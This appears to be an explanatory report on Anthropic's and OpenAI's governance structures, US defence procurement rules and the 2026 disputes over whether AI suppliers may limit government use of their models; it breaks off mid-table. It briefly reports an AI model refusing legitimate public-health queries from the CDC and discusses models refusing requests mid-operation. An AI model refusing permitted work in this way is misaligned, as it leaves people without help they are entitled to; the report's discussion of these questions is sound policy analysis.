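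At that stage, investors seemed to hold the power. According to a research paper that Fortune reported on in June, Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. That is a serious weakness for a mission-constrained company, because the trust exists to resist those same investors when profit and mission conflict.

The share sale moved much of this power to insiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This probably explains Class E, which gives employees no money but a vote on a few matters, presumably including changes to the trust. Mowshowitz's summary of the filing's main points gives no percentage, and the exact threshold for overruling the trust remains uncertain.

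How easily the founders could override the trust depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose Anthropic counted an override by general voting power, in which the founders have 50.1%. They would need another 16.6 percentage points to reach two-thirds, or about a third of the Class A votes, and they already own many Class A shares. If the threshold were 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes, and a few large investment funds might be able to stop them. Under either rule, public investors could not override the trust without the founders. Requiring a separate employee vote would add another veto, held by people who may care more about the mission than the average fund manager does but who also own a lot of stock.

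The trust could also lose its share to someone else. KSL reports that the filing covers this case and would still require directors to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit. This protection is modest because, although the balancing duty would remain, directors can satisfy it while handing control of the company to lenders, as the *Drakes Landing* ruling showed.

A related problem is that the trustees themselves might neglect the mission. At OpenAI, an attorney general could sue the Foundation on the public's behalf. At Anthropic, according to the 2023 article on the Harvard Law School Forum, which the company's advisers helped to write, the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, none of whom represent the public. Anthropic created the trust to make its directors answerable to someone other than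 investors, but investors and the company's own management are the people best placed to hold the trustees to their purpose.

### Who decides on a disputed contract

Suppose the Pentagon offers Anthropic a large contract with an "any lawful use" clause, and the founders and trustees disagree about whether to sign.

Anthropic's trustees cannot directly forbid a government contract. Popular AI notes that the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can only give advice and choose directors. The chief executive and his staff negotiate the contract, and the board may approve it, reject it or leave the decision to them. Stockholders don't vote on ordinary sales, so the founders' 50.1% gives them no direct say either. The founders' influence comes mostly from their jobs, since Dario Amodei is the chief executive and his sister is the president.

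If the matter reaches the board, the four directors chosen by the trust can outvote the other three. They could also dismiss the chief executive if he ignored them. But the balancing duty requires them to use their own judgment, so a trustee who thinks the contract betrays the mission can't order them to vote against it. The trust can replace them with people who share its view, but finding suitable directors takes time, and a government customer may want an answer within days.

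An empty seat could change the result of a board vote. loops reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Under the charter at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke any tie. If those three had opposed the contract and the other three directors had supported it, he would have decided. The trust could have prevented the tie by filling the vacancy.

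If the trust installed a board that refused the contract, the founders' only remaining formal response would be to persuade enough employees, and perhaps investors, to change the trust. That fight would be public and unusual for a newly listed company, so each side has reason to settle early. In practice the founders probably decide most such questions, because they run the company and the trustees would have to consider a contract important enough to replace directors over.

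The trustees would not necessarily be the ones to refuse the government. Anthropic wants people with expertise in national security among them, and two of the current four have it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks much more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees of that kind might see a refusal as reckless if it angered the government and endangered the company.

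At OpenAI the same dispute would take fewer steps to resolve, because the Foundation could replace the company's entire board and no founder or investor has a rival block of votes. The Foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a new model built for the Pentagon. Whether it could stop OpenAI from selling the Pentagon a model already on the market is less clear, because only the use would be new. The directors would have to ignore the revenue if that use counted as a safety or security issue, but they could weigh it, like any other PBC board, if the use counted as an ordinary commercial question. Altman and his staff would make the initial classification.

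### Pursuing a mission or paying for one

In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), the legal scholars Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that pursue a mission through their own business from those that earn income to fund a charitable parent's work. In the first kind, the mission succeeds or fails through what the company makes and whom it sells to. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the second kind can justify defence contracts more easily.

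Suppose a foundation pays for cancer research and owns a company that makes aircraft parts. If the company starts supplying an air force, the foundation has more money for cancer research, and nobody could say that the company has abandoned its purpose. A company that exists to make AI safe for humanity has a harder task if it supplies the same air force, because it has to explain how that use of its AI serves humanity and can't do so by pointing to the profit.

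OpenAI has features of both. Its Foundation owns a quarter of the company and has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on protection against the risks of AI, as a charity with a profitable subsidiary would. But the company shares the Foundation's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under the attorneys general's conditions, the company's conduct is also part of the charitable work. A foundation that wanted only income would not need a committee that can halt the company's products. The proposals that Aprill criticised would have made OpenAI much more like the income-earning kind by reducing the nonprofit to making grants. OpenAI can therefore use the argument from income to defend an agreement with the Pentagon, but its directors are not allowed to rely on that argument for any question of safety.

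The income from a single contract is also small. If a $200 million contract earned $40 million in profit and the company paid it all out, the Foundation would get $10.4 million, compared with a $25 billion programme. The argument is stronger if refusing would make the company lose many other customers, because that could reduce the value of the Foundation's whole stake.

Anthropic's trust fits the other description almost perfectly. Its Class T stock has no claim on profits, so the trust gains nothing from any sale, and it has no grants to pay for. Trustees would have to defend a military contract by appealing to the mission, for example with the argument that democracies need good AI for their defence, which they may find convincing.

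At the offering price, the stock the founders have pledged to give away is worth about $112 billion, and the charitable fund's shares are worth about $70 billion more. Every contract that raises the share price increases what the founders can give, which gives the people who hold 50.1% of the general vote a respectable reason to sign it. This money does not turn Anthropic into a company that exists to fund charity, because neither the fund's shares nor the pledges carry any special power over the trust's seats.

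Eldar and Ørberg's distinction is therefore more useful for predicting a company's stated reasons than its actions. The Foundation could dismiss OpenAI's board over a defence contract whichever kind of company OpenAI is. A company that exists purely for its mission can still sign such a contract if the people who choose its directors believe that arming the government is part of that mission.

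## Do procurement rules assume that suppliers seek profit?

US federal rules treat profit as a way to get good work from suppliers, but they don't require suppliers to seek it. Officials examine profit closely only when they build up a price from the supplier's costs, which they don't do for most commercial software. The Pentagon aims to pay nonprofits a lower fee than companies, and it bases the fees of some research centres on what they need. It treats a public benefit corporation (PBC) like any other for-profit company.

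### Profit as a motivator

The assumption is plainest in *15.404-4 Profit* (2026), the codified FAR section on profit, under which the government and its suppliers should both be concerned with profit "as a motivator of efficient and effective contract performance". Officials should not save money merely by cutting the supplier's profit, because decent returns encourage efficient work, attract the most capable companies and maintain the industrial base. "Profit" here means what the government agrees to pay above the costs it allows. The supplier may keep less, because it must cover any costs the government doesn't allow.

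The version of the FAR that agencies now use keeps the procedures for setting profit but drops the passage about motivation. According to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the council formally proposed a new Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, on 18 September 2026. It took comments until 19 October and gave no date for a final rule. The guide *FAR Companion Version 1* preserves some of the older policies, but only as advice.

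The factors that officials weigh when they set a profit target still reflect the assumption that suppliers seek profit. Officials should offer more to suppliers that take on harder work or more financial risk, invest their own money, or have a good record of controlling costs. This makes sense only if suppliers respond to money, but they can care about other things too. The directors of a public benefit corporation must give some weight to stockholders' returns, so a higher fee gives them a reason to accept a contract, although other considerations may outweigh it.

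Another of these factors rewards support for federal social programmes, such as those for small businesses, workers with disabilities and energy conservation. Supporting a public purpose can therefore raise a supplier's profit, but only if the government chose that purpose.

### When officials look at profit at all

Officials don't have to analyse profit unless they are negotiating from the supplier's costs. For a commercial product, or when competition has set the price, they cannot demand cost data that the supplier has formally certified as accurate. They look mainly at what competitors charge and what other customers pay. At the Pentagon, even non-commercial contracts awarded since 1 July 2026 generally need certified data only above $10 million, up from $2.5 million. An official buying the $6 million maintenance software would not normally ask how much of the price was profit.

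Cost-based contracts should also become rarer. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) reports that fixed-price contracts are now the "default and preferred contract type". Above certain values, which vary by agency, most other types need a written justification and the agency head's approval.

A supplier doesn't have to make a profit on every sale. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, records an August 2025 agreement to supply the company's Claude models to all three branches of government for a nominal $1. OpenAI charged the same price that month. Anthropic may have had a public-spirited reason for charging so little, but a company that only wanted market share might have done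 the same.

Some AI work falls outside these rules. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It was a prototype "other transaction", a kind of deal that Congress has exempted from most procurement regulation, including the FAR's rules on profit.

### The fee on a $100 million contract

Suppose the Pentagon commissions a new image-analysis system. It agrees to reimburse the developer's costs, which both sides estimate at $100 million, and to pay a fixed fee on top.

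By law, the fee on such a contract may not exceed 15% of the estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, or 10% for most other work. For architects and engineers who design public works, the limit is 6% of the estimated construction cost. The codified FAR and the rewritten version give the same three limits. The developer in this example could therefore receive a fee of at most $15 million, but the contracting officer would normally aim for much less.

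The Department of Defense has used its current formula since 16 March 2026. The officer starts with performance risk, which covers technical difficulty and the effort of managing the work, and normally allows 5% of costs for it. The officer then adds an amount for the financial risk that the type of contract puts on the supplier. When the government reimburses costs and pays a fixed fee, it bears nearly all of that risk, so the normal addition is only 0.5%. The formula can also reward investment in equipment and success in cutting costs. If neither applies, the target for a for-profit developer with $100 million in costs is $5.5 million.

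For a nonprofit, the officer subtracts 1% of costs, which leaves $4.5 million. Some nonprofits get even less because a part of the Pentagon has committed to sustaining them through contracts of this kind. For them, the officer deducts up to 1% for contract risk instead of adding an amount for it.

| Supplier and contract | Performance risk | Contract risk | Nonprofit reduction | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
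| For-profit company, costs plus fixed fee | $5m | $0.5m | None | $5.5m |
| Most nonprofits, costs plus fixed fee | $5m | $0.5m | –$1m | $4.5m |
| Nonprofit with sustaining support, costs plus fixed fee | $5m | –$1m to $0 | –$1m | $3m to $4m |
| For-profit company, fixed price without government financing | $5m | $5m | None | $10m |

The gap is wider for innovative work. If the system involves significant new technology, the officer may allow a company about 9% instead of 5% for the technical part of performance risk, but cannot do this for a nonprofit. If technical difficulty counts for 60% of performance risk and management for 40%, the company's target rises to $7.9 million while the nonprofit's stays at $4.5 million.

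These figures are the officer's negotiating targets, so the final fee may differ. The formula includes no reason for giving nonprofits less. A plausible one is that they pay no income tax on this work and no dividends, so they need a smaller surplus to stay in business.

A fixed fee is also a weak motivator. The developer gets the same $5.5 million whether the work costs $90 million or $110 million, though it might lose future business after a bad overrun. Under a fixed price of $110 million, it would make $20 million if it spent $90 million and lose $10 million if it spent $120 million. The government has dropped the sentence about profit as a motivator while moving towards fixed-price contracts, which rely most on profit to motivate suppliers.

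A company that cares less about profit might respond less to that incentive, but it might also be less tempted to skimp on tests that the government can't check. Neither the old rules nor the new ones direct an officer to adjust a company's fee for this.

### Why a PBC counts as an ordinary company

The Pentagon's lower fee applies only to organisations that are exempt from federal income tax and operate exclusively for charitable, scientific or educational purposes. Their earnings must not benefit any private shareholder or individual, and they must stay out of lobbying and election campaigns.

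A PBC with private stockholders fails the second condition. OpenAI fails it despite its foundation's control, because investors and employees own most of the stock. Its old profit cap would not have changed that, since investors could still receive earnings up to the cap. Anthropic fails it too, because the company is the bidder and its stockholders have a claim on profits, even though its trust does not. Even a PBC wholly owned by a charity would normally fail the fourth condition, because PBC status does not exempt a company from tax. All of these companies would start from the $5.5 million target.

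PBC status makes no difference in a competition, because officials may judge proposals only on the factors they announced. Some of these factors go beyond price and quality. The Pentagon lets officers favour bidders that will use members of the Selected Reserve, part-time troops who drill regularly. In many large purchases, officers must also consider how much of the work would go to small businesses. A stated public benefit is not on the Pentagon's list of required factors. It could still help indirectly, for example if the company's mission had led it to test thoroughly and an agency asked for evidence of safety testing.

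This neutrality is reasonable, since the label alone tells a buyer very little.

### Suppliers that the government binds to a mission

The government has decided against using an ordinary profit-seeking supplier for some work. In the 1950s the Air Force relied on a private company, Ramo-Wooldridge, for technical direction of its ballistic missile programme. Rivals objected that the company could use its inside knowledge of their designs to compete against them. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force arranged for a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, to take over much of this role in 1960.

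Aerospace now runs a federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, which advises on military and intelligence space programmes. An FFRDC meets a long-term research need that the sponsoring agency could not meet as well with its own staff or ordinary contractors. MITRE, another nonprofit, runs FFRDCs for several agencies, including the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration. RAND's FFRDCs include one for the Army and one for the Air Force.

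FFRDCs accept restrictions that few companies would. They may not compete with private companies for federal work, except to run an FFRDC. They must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose their affairs to the sponsor, which also controls what they may do for other customers. Sponsors must review the need for a centre before renewing its agreement, which can last up to five years. Congress has also capped the staff time that the Pentagon may buy from its centres each year.

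In return, they get access to government plans and other suppliers' confidential data that ordinary contractors rarely see. The sponsor can also award them work without competition, and the relationship often lasts for decades. The FAR's rules on these centres are in Part 35, which the council included in its September proposals.

The Pentagon's fee policy for federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) is the clearest exception to the assumption that profit motivates suppliers. Contracting officers may not use the standard formula to set a nonprofit centre's fee. They must first consider whether the centre should get any fee, given its retained earnings from Pentagon work, its plans to buy facilities, its need for cash and the ordinary costs that the government doesn't reimburse. Any fee is mainly meant to keep the centre solvent, so one with plenty of cash and no plans to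 buy facilities might get nothing beyond its costs.

An FFRDC is only a partial model for an AI company with a public mission. Both promise to put something ahead of profit, but an FFRDC's mission comes largely from its customer. The sponsor defines the work, renews the agreement and decides what to do with the results. It expects honest advice, even when it is unwelcome, but does not normally give the centre a say in which wars the advice serves. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own missions, so they can conclude that a customer's plans conflict with those missions.

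The operator of an FFRDC doesn't have to be a nonprofit either. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, an FFRDC that works on nuclear weapons. An industrial company can run an FFRDC if it keeps the centre separate from its other business. An AI company could in principle set up such a unit, but the unit could not compete for ordinary federal contracts, which are mostly what AI companies want from the government.

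### Preferences for constrained bidders

Other rules favour suppliers with a social purpose. Federal law requires agencies to buy certain goods and services from nonprofits that employ people who are blind or have significant disabilities. The preference depends on whom the supplier employs, which officials can check.

San Francisco instead tried rewarding legal status, adopting a 4% discount in 2012 for benefit corporations that bid on its contracts. Officials apply a discount of this kind only when comparing bids, and the city pays the winner's full bid. If an ordinary company bid $1 million and a benefit corporation bid $1.03 million, officials would treat the second bid as $988,800. The benefit corporation would win, and the city would pay $30,000 more than the lowest bid. If the benefit corporation bid $1.05 million, it would lose even with the discount.

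A company can acquire the status without changing its behaviour, which is a weakness of this approach. For example, a company that regularly bids for city work could amend its charter, receive the discount and treat its workers exactly as before. The city could defend the extra $30,000 more easily if it also checked what the public got for it.

The European Union asks for more. Article 77 of its 2014 procurement directive lets member states allow public bodies to reserve contracts for certain organisations, so that others cannot bid. This covers only specified health, social and cultural services, and the organisation must meet all of these conditions:

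- Its objective is a public service mission linked to the services it would provide.
- It reinvests its profits in that objective, or distributes them only on a participatory basis.
- Its ownership or management involves employees, users or other stakeholders.
- The same public body has not awarded it a contract for those services under Article 77 in the past three years.

A reserved contract may last no more than three years. A cooperative of home-care workers could therefore use one to get started, but it would then have to win the work in open competition or wait until it qualified for another reserved contract. The European Commission's 2026 work programme includes a revision of the EU's procurement directives, so these conditions may change.

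Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would qualify under Article 77. They don't provide the listed services, and their investors expect a share of the profits without taking part in the work. But the article shows that a government can define a mission-constrained supplier by how it uses its money and who takes part in running it. US federal rules contain no comparable definition for companies.

### Responsibility and debarment

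Before awarding a contract, a contracting officer checks a company's "business ethics," which mostly means honest dealing, such as paying taxes and not defrauding customers, and the company is not favored for having an admirable charter.

The government can also exclude a company from new contracts. *Subpart 9.4* of the codified FAR covers the two main procedures, suspension and debarment. Suspension is temporary and usually lasts while an investigation or court case continues. Debarment runs for a fixed period, generally no more than three years. Both normally apply across the executive branch, and the government may use them only to protect itself, not to punish. The company gets notice of the reasons and a chance to respond.

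The usual grounds for barring a supplier from government contracts are fraud, bribery, tax evasion and similar dishonesty, or serious failures on earlier contracts. They include deliberately failing to perform a signed contract, but not declining to bid or rejecting terms during negotiations. A company that refuses work on ethical grounds after signing is therefore at much greater risk of being barred than one that refuses at the start, even if its reasons are just as good.

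Officials can also exclude a company for any other cause serious enough to affect its present responsibility. An official who argued that a supplier that puts its mission first will be unreliable in a crisis would have a weak case without evidence that the company had broken a contract or misled somebody, because when a limit is written into a contract, the government knows in advance what it is buying. When the Pentagon moved to exclude Anthropic in 2026, it used a supply chain statute instead.

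### Security clearance and unusual owners

A company needs a facility clearance before it can work with classified information. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor the company, normally because a particular contract requires access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then examines who owns and runs the company. The senior manager, the board's chair and the main security officials need personal clearances, but the company can formally exclude other directors from classified matters.

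The examiners look hardest for foreign ownership, control or influence. They assess whether a foreign interest has the power to affect the company's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work, even if it has never used that power. They have to look beyond the share register, because a foreign fund with 8% of the stock and no right to choose a director may matter less than a lender that can veto the company's budget.

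If foreign ownership raises a problem, the company can often keep or obtain its security clearance by changing who controls it. For a small foreign holding without a board seat, a formal board resolution excluding the investor from classified matters may be enough. When a foreign investor owns the whole company, one solution is a special security agreement, which lets the owner keep some representation on the board but requires independent American directors to outnumber its representatives.

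A voting trust or proxy agreement goes further. The foreign owner transfers legal title to its shares to trustees under a voting trust, or keeps the shares but hands over the votes under a proxy agreement. At least three trustees or proxy holders then sit on the board and exercise nearly all the rights of ownership. They must be American citizens with security clearances and government approval, and have no earlier ties to the company or its owner. The owner still receives the profits, but it can keep a veto over only a few major steps, such as selling the business, merging it or filing for bankruptcy.

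Suppose a British engineering group buys an American radar company. Under a proxy agreement, the group could collect all of the company's profit, but it could not order the company's board to fire the chief executive or share a classified design with the group.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles these proxy arrangements. In both, people with no financial stake choose directors, while the investors who receive the profits cannot. But the government approves proxy holders and expects them to protect classified information, whereas Anthropic's trustees serve the company's stated purpose. Because of proxy arrangements, clearance officials are used to companies whose owners have given up control. Such a structure does not disqualify a supplier, but officials care about who holds control in the owners' place.

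In a review of foreign influence, Anthropic's trust could help as well as hurt. The company's investors have included the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and a structure that stops investors from choosing most of the board limits what a foreign investor can demand. But examiners would want to understand the trustees' power to choose directors, because a trustee with close ties to a foreign government could be a problem even without owning shares. The rules on personal clearances can also cover officials with indirect authority over a company's management. It is unclear whether that includes trustees who choose the directors but have no role in running the company.

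The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout its work for the Pentagon, so examiners evidently did not treat those limits as disqualifying. Claude also passed separate technical checks in June 2025, which authorised it for the most sensitive levels of unclassified government cloud work.

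The clearance is weaker evidence about trust control. The trust had existed since 2023, before defence agencies began using Claude, so the examiners very probably knew about it. But the court's account of the vetting does not mention the trust, and the examiners may have approved it as it stood, asked for changes or found it irrelevant. The trust's right to choose directors was also designed to grow in stages, so the trust may not have controlled a majority of the board at the time.

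Anthropic's November share sale has since brought in public investors and left the founders with a controlling vote. Companies with clearances must report significant changes in ownership and management, and the security agency can then review their clearances. Examiners are more used to founders with voting control than to a purpose trust, but they would still need to know how the founders and the trust divide power.

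Clearance examiners also assess whether a company can be trusted with secrets, which is a narrower question than the one that later divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. A company can protect every classified file it receives and still refuse to let the government use its product for a particular kind of attack.

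## Can a supplier limit what a government does with its product?

A supplier can limit how a government uses its product if the government agrees to the limit in a contract. The government can refuse and buy elsewhere, and federal law overrides some terms even after both sides have signed. Enforcing a limit is harder than agreeing on one because a supplier often cannot see what a military customer does with its software. Since January 2026, the Pentagon has tried to keep such limits out of its AI contracts.

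### How a usage policy comes to bind an agency

A usage policy on a company's website does not bind an agency that never agreed to it. The policy normally enters a federal contract as part of the seller's commercial licence. The Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation has long treated commercial software licences the same way the regulation does. It directs officials who need wider rights to negotiate for them and write them into the licence.

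Suppose the Army wants a chatbot to draft supply orders, and the seller's usage policy bans using it to track individuals. The seller attaches the policy to its quotation, and the contracting officer can accept it, reject it or ask for a narrower one. If the officer accepts, the Army has bought the right to use the chatbot for everything except tracking individuals. If the seller later adds a ban on ordering ammunition, a soldier can't bind the Army to it by clicking "I agree" on an updated login screen, because only a contracting officer can commit the government.

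Four technology trade associations defended commercial contracting practices in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic. They argue that government and industry have relied on these practices for decades, and that the Pentagon turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding about national security. They are right that a usage policy is a commercial term like any other. But a buyer may reject commercial terms, and the rules let the agency decide what it needs.

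### Terms that federal law will not enforce

Some ordinary licence terms fail whoever signs them, such as a promise that the government will cover the supplier's losses. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government buy from, has long listed others in its standard commercial terms:

- The supplier cannot impose a state's law on the government, or normally require binding arbitration.
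- The licence cannot renew itself and bill the agency for another year.
- The supplier cannot make material changes to the licence on its own.
- The supplier cannot cut off access because it believes the agency has broken the licence. It must bring a claim and keep performing in the meantime.

The rule against cutting off access matters most for a usage policy, because an AI company ordinarily enforces its policy by closing the customer's account. When an agency buys on GSA's terms, the company can still prohibit certain uses, but it can't close the agency's account, which would be the quickest way to enforce the prohibition.

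None of these rules voids a limit just because it stops an agency from doing something lawful. A government that wants to use a product for any lawful purpose therefore has to negotiate for that right, or write its own clause that takes priority over the supplier's terms.

### When another company stands in between

AI developers often sell to agencies through a cloud provider or a prime contractor. In these cases, the developer's limits on use bind the agency only if every contract in the chain repeats them.

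According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's limits applied to the Pentagon through a special usage policy, which the platform companies that supplied Claude agreed to. By January 2026, that policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In contrast, TechRadar reports that the Pentagon could for a time use OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which was not subject to the same policies as OpenAI's own products. Microsoft had a licence to the technology and its own contract with the Pentagon, so OpenAI's limits did not automatically apply.

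A prime contractor that builds on another company's model may have to pass the government's terms on to the model's developer, which lawyers call flow-down. Suppose a company of 20 people sells an agency a tool for sorting benefit claims, built on a large developer's model. Baker Botts points out that such a contractor may have only a click-through agreement with the developer, which it cannot negotiate. If the agency's contract forbids the model to refuse lawful requests and the developer's policy requires it to refuse some, the small company cannot comply with both. The developer has made no commitment to the government and may not know that a federal agency is using its model.

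### A promise, a refusal and control over deployment

A contractual promise is easy to write, and it can depend on distinctions that software cannot make, such as whether a search is lawful. But the supplier must rely on the customer's honesty unless it can check compliance. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were only promises, since the court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor see that use directly.

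A supplier can also build limits into the product. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that look for prohibited activity and may block it. The commercial version of Claude has both safeguards. A refusal takes effect immediately, without a court's involvement, but it can easily block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, possibly because questions about disease can look like questions about biological weapons. Anthropic and its partners then changed the arrangement to suit the agency's work.

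Finally, a supplier can keep control over where and how the product runs. If the model stays on servers the supplier operates, the supplier can update the classifiers and may be able to examine how people use the model. If the supplier hands over a copy to run on a drone or a ship, it loses most of that control. On a classified network, the supplier also needs staff with security clearances, and they may see only what the customer allows.

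Contractual and technical limits work better together. A classifier can alert the supplier to a use that the contract forbids, and the contract can prohibit the customer from disabling the classifier. But a contract can also require the supplier to weaken its safeguards on request.

### What happens if the government breaks its promise

A supplier that suspects a breach first needs evidence. It then normally submits a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency the supplier is accusing. If the officer rejects the claim, the supplier can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. A subcontractor usually has to persuade the prime contractor to bring the claim.

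The usual remedy is money, which is poorly suited to a broken usage policy. If an agency pays $5 million for a model and then uses it for forbidden surveillance, the supplier has still been paid and may be unable to prove any loss. Even a successful claim can bring in little money. The German software company Bitmanagement sued the US Navy for more than $150 million for copying its graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers. An appeals court agreed in 2021 that the Navy had exceeded its licence, but the company was awarded only $154,400, based on what the Navy would have paid for its actual use.

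Secrecy can keep courts from settling a supplier's dispute with the government. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a case about a cancelled stealth aircraft that courts could not resolve without exposing state secrets, so it left both sides where they had stood before they sued. A supplier that objected to a classified use of its AI could face the same result.

OpenAI writes in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it could terminate the agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". This overstates a supplier's rights in an ordinary federal purchase, where the supplier must keep working during a dispute. A supplier that stopped work and turned out to be wrong about the breach would be in default. OpenAI may have negotiated a stronger right to terminate, but the terms it has published don't include one.

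The Pentagon's argument from continuity is strongest against a supplier's right to stop work. Commanders who plan an operation with an AI model need it to keep working until the operation ends. If the supplier could withdraw the model whenever it suspected a breach, a dispute over the contract's meaning could put soldiers at risk. A model that started refusing requests mid-operation would cause the same problem.

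The argument is weaker against a ban that both sides agreed to before the work began. A planner who knows that the model is barred from selecting targets can use something else for that task from the start. The contract could also require the supplier to keep providing the service for, say, 90 days after it reports a breach, which would give the Pentagon time to find a replacement. Vague bans are harder to defend, because neither side knows in advance which uses they cover.

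### The Pentagon's memorandum of 9 January

In a memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary responsible for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

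A memorandum of this kind instructs officials and does not change any supplier's existing contract. In the next negotiation, however, it leaves the contracting officer little freedom to accept the seller's limits. It also amounts to a general statement of the Pentagon's needs under the rule on commercial licences. Any licence that forbids a lawful military use now fails to meet those needs, whether or not a particular office wants that use.

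Other instructions in the memorandum also put pressure on suppliers' safeguards. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to adapt or test safeguards for military work. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

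Hegseth told programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace quickly, without the prime contractor's help. This offers another way to address the continuity problem, because any one supplier's limits matter less if the Pentagon can change models within days. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, also told reporters that he wanted to avoid dependence on a single vendor, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Pentagon achieves this, it will have a weaker case for insisting that every supplier accept every lawful use.

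### The GSA clause, from March to October

GSA went further in a draft contract clause that it released on 6 March. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms of the supplier's own.

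The draft banned refusals but also said that suppliers did not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, which left the scope of the ban unclear. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests, but not retrain a model that had learned in training to decline the same requests, even though the agency would still have received a refusal. The draft also let an agency and a supplier revise the licence paragraph for an individual order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have restored some of its limits.

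Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reported that GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new Schedule contracts, which agencies across the government use to order commercial products. These contracts typically include the vendor's standard licence, according to a law firm alert carried by Mondaq, but the draft clause did not mention such licences. Companies objected, and GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause.

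On 17 June GSA published a very different version. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that it dropped both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. Under this version, the government could use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. For example, an agency that ordered a chatbot to summarise public comments could not use it for surveillance under that order.

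The June draft was stricter in other ways. The parties could no longer agree to revise the clause for a single order, and changes needed the contracting officer's written authorisation. Contractors also had to ensure that their models were truthful and free of ideological manipulation, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause trouble for companies whose models have built-in safety policies, because an official might interpret a developer's caution as bias.

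GSA's third version has been in force since 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier. FedScoop reporter Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before formally changing them. GSA can withdraw it or make it permanent after a public comment period.

The clause covers purchases in which a large language model handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements. Neither account reports that GSA brought back the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. A supplier's usage limit can therefore probably stand if it fits the work the agency ordered and doesn't conflict with the clause.

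| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The contract's purposes and scope of work | No reported return to "any lawful" |
| Refusals under the supplier's policy | Forbidden | No express ban | No reported return of the ban |
| Companies in the supply chain | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
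| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

The October version eases the small contractor's flow-down problem but does not remove it. The contractor must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, and it remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model's output more biased, less truthful or less safe. This gives agencies some warning when a supplier changes its safeguards, but the supplier gets no such notice when an agency changes how it uses the model.

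Congress could settle the matter by statute. In late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI, though committees planned to take up the annual defence bill in the summer. One advocacy group wanted a "five-second rule" to give a person supervising an AI weapon time to think before approving an attack. Such a rule would change what an "any lawful use" clause permits without anyone having to renegotiate a contract.

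### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon has been more successful than GSA in getting the wording it wanted. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems and had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI reached its agreement four days later, and Google followed in late April. By early May, according to Fortune (2026), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar language.

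The permissions are nearly identical, but the reported limits are not.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | All lawful purposes | All lawful uses | All lawful uses |
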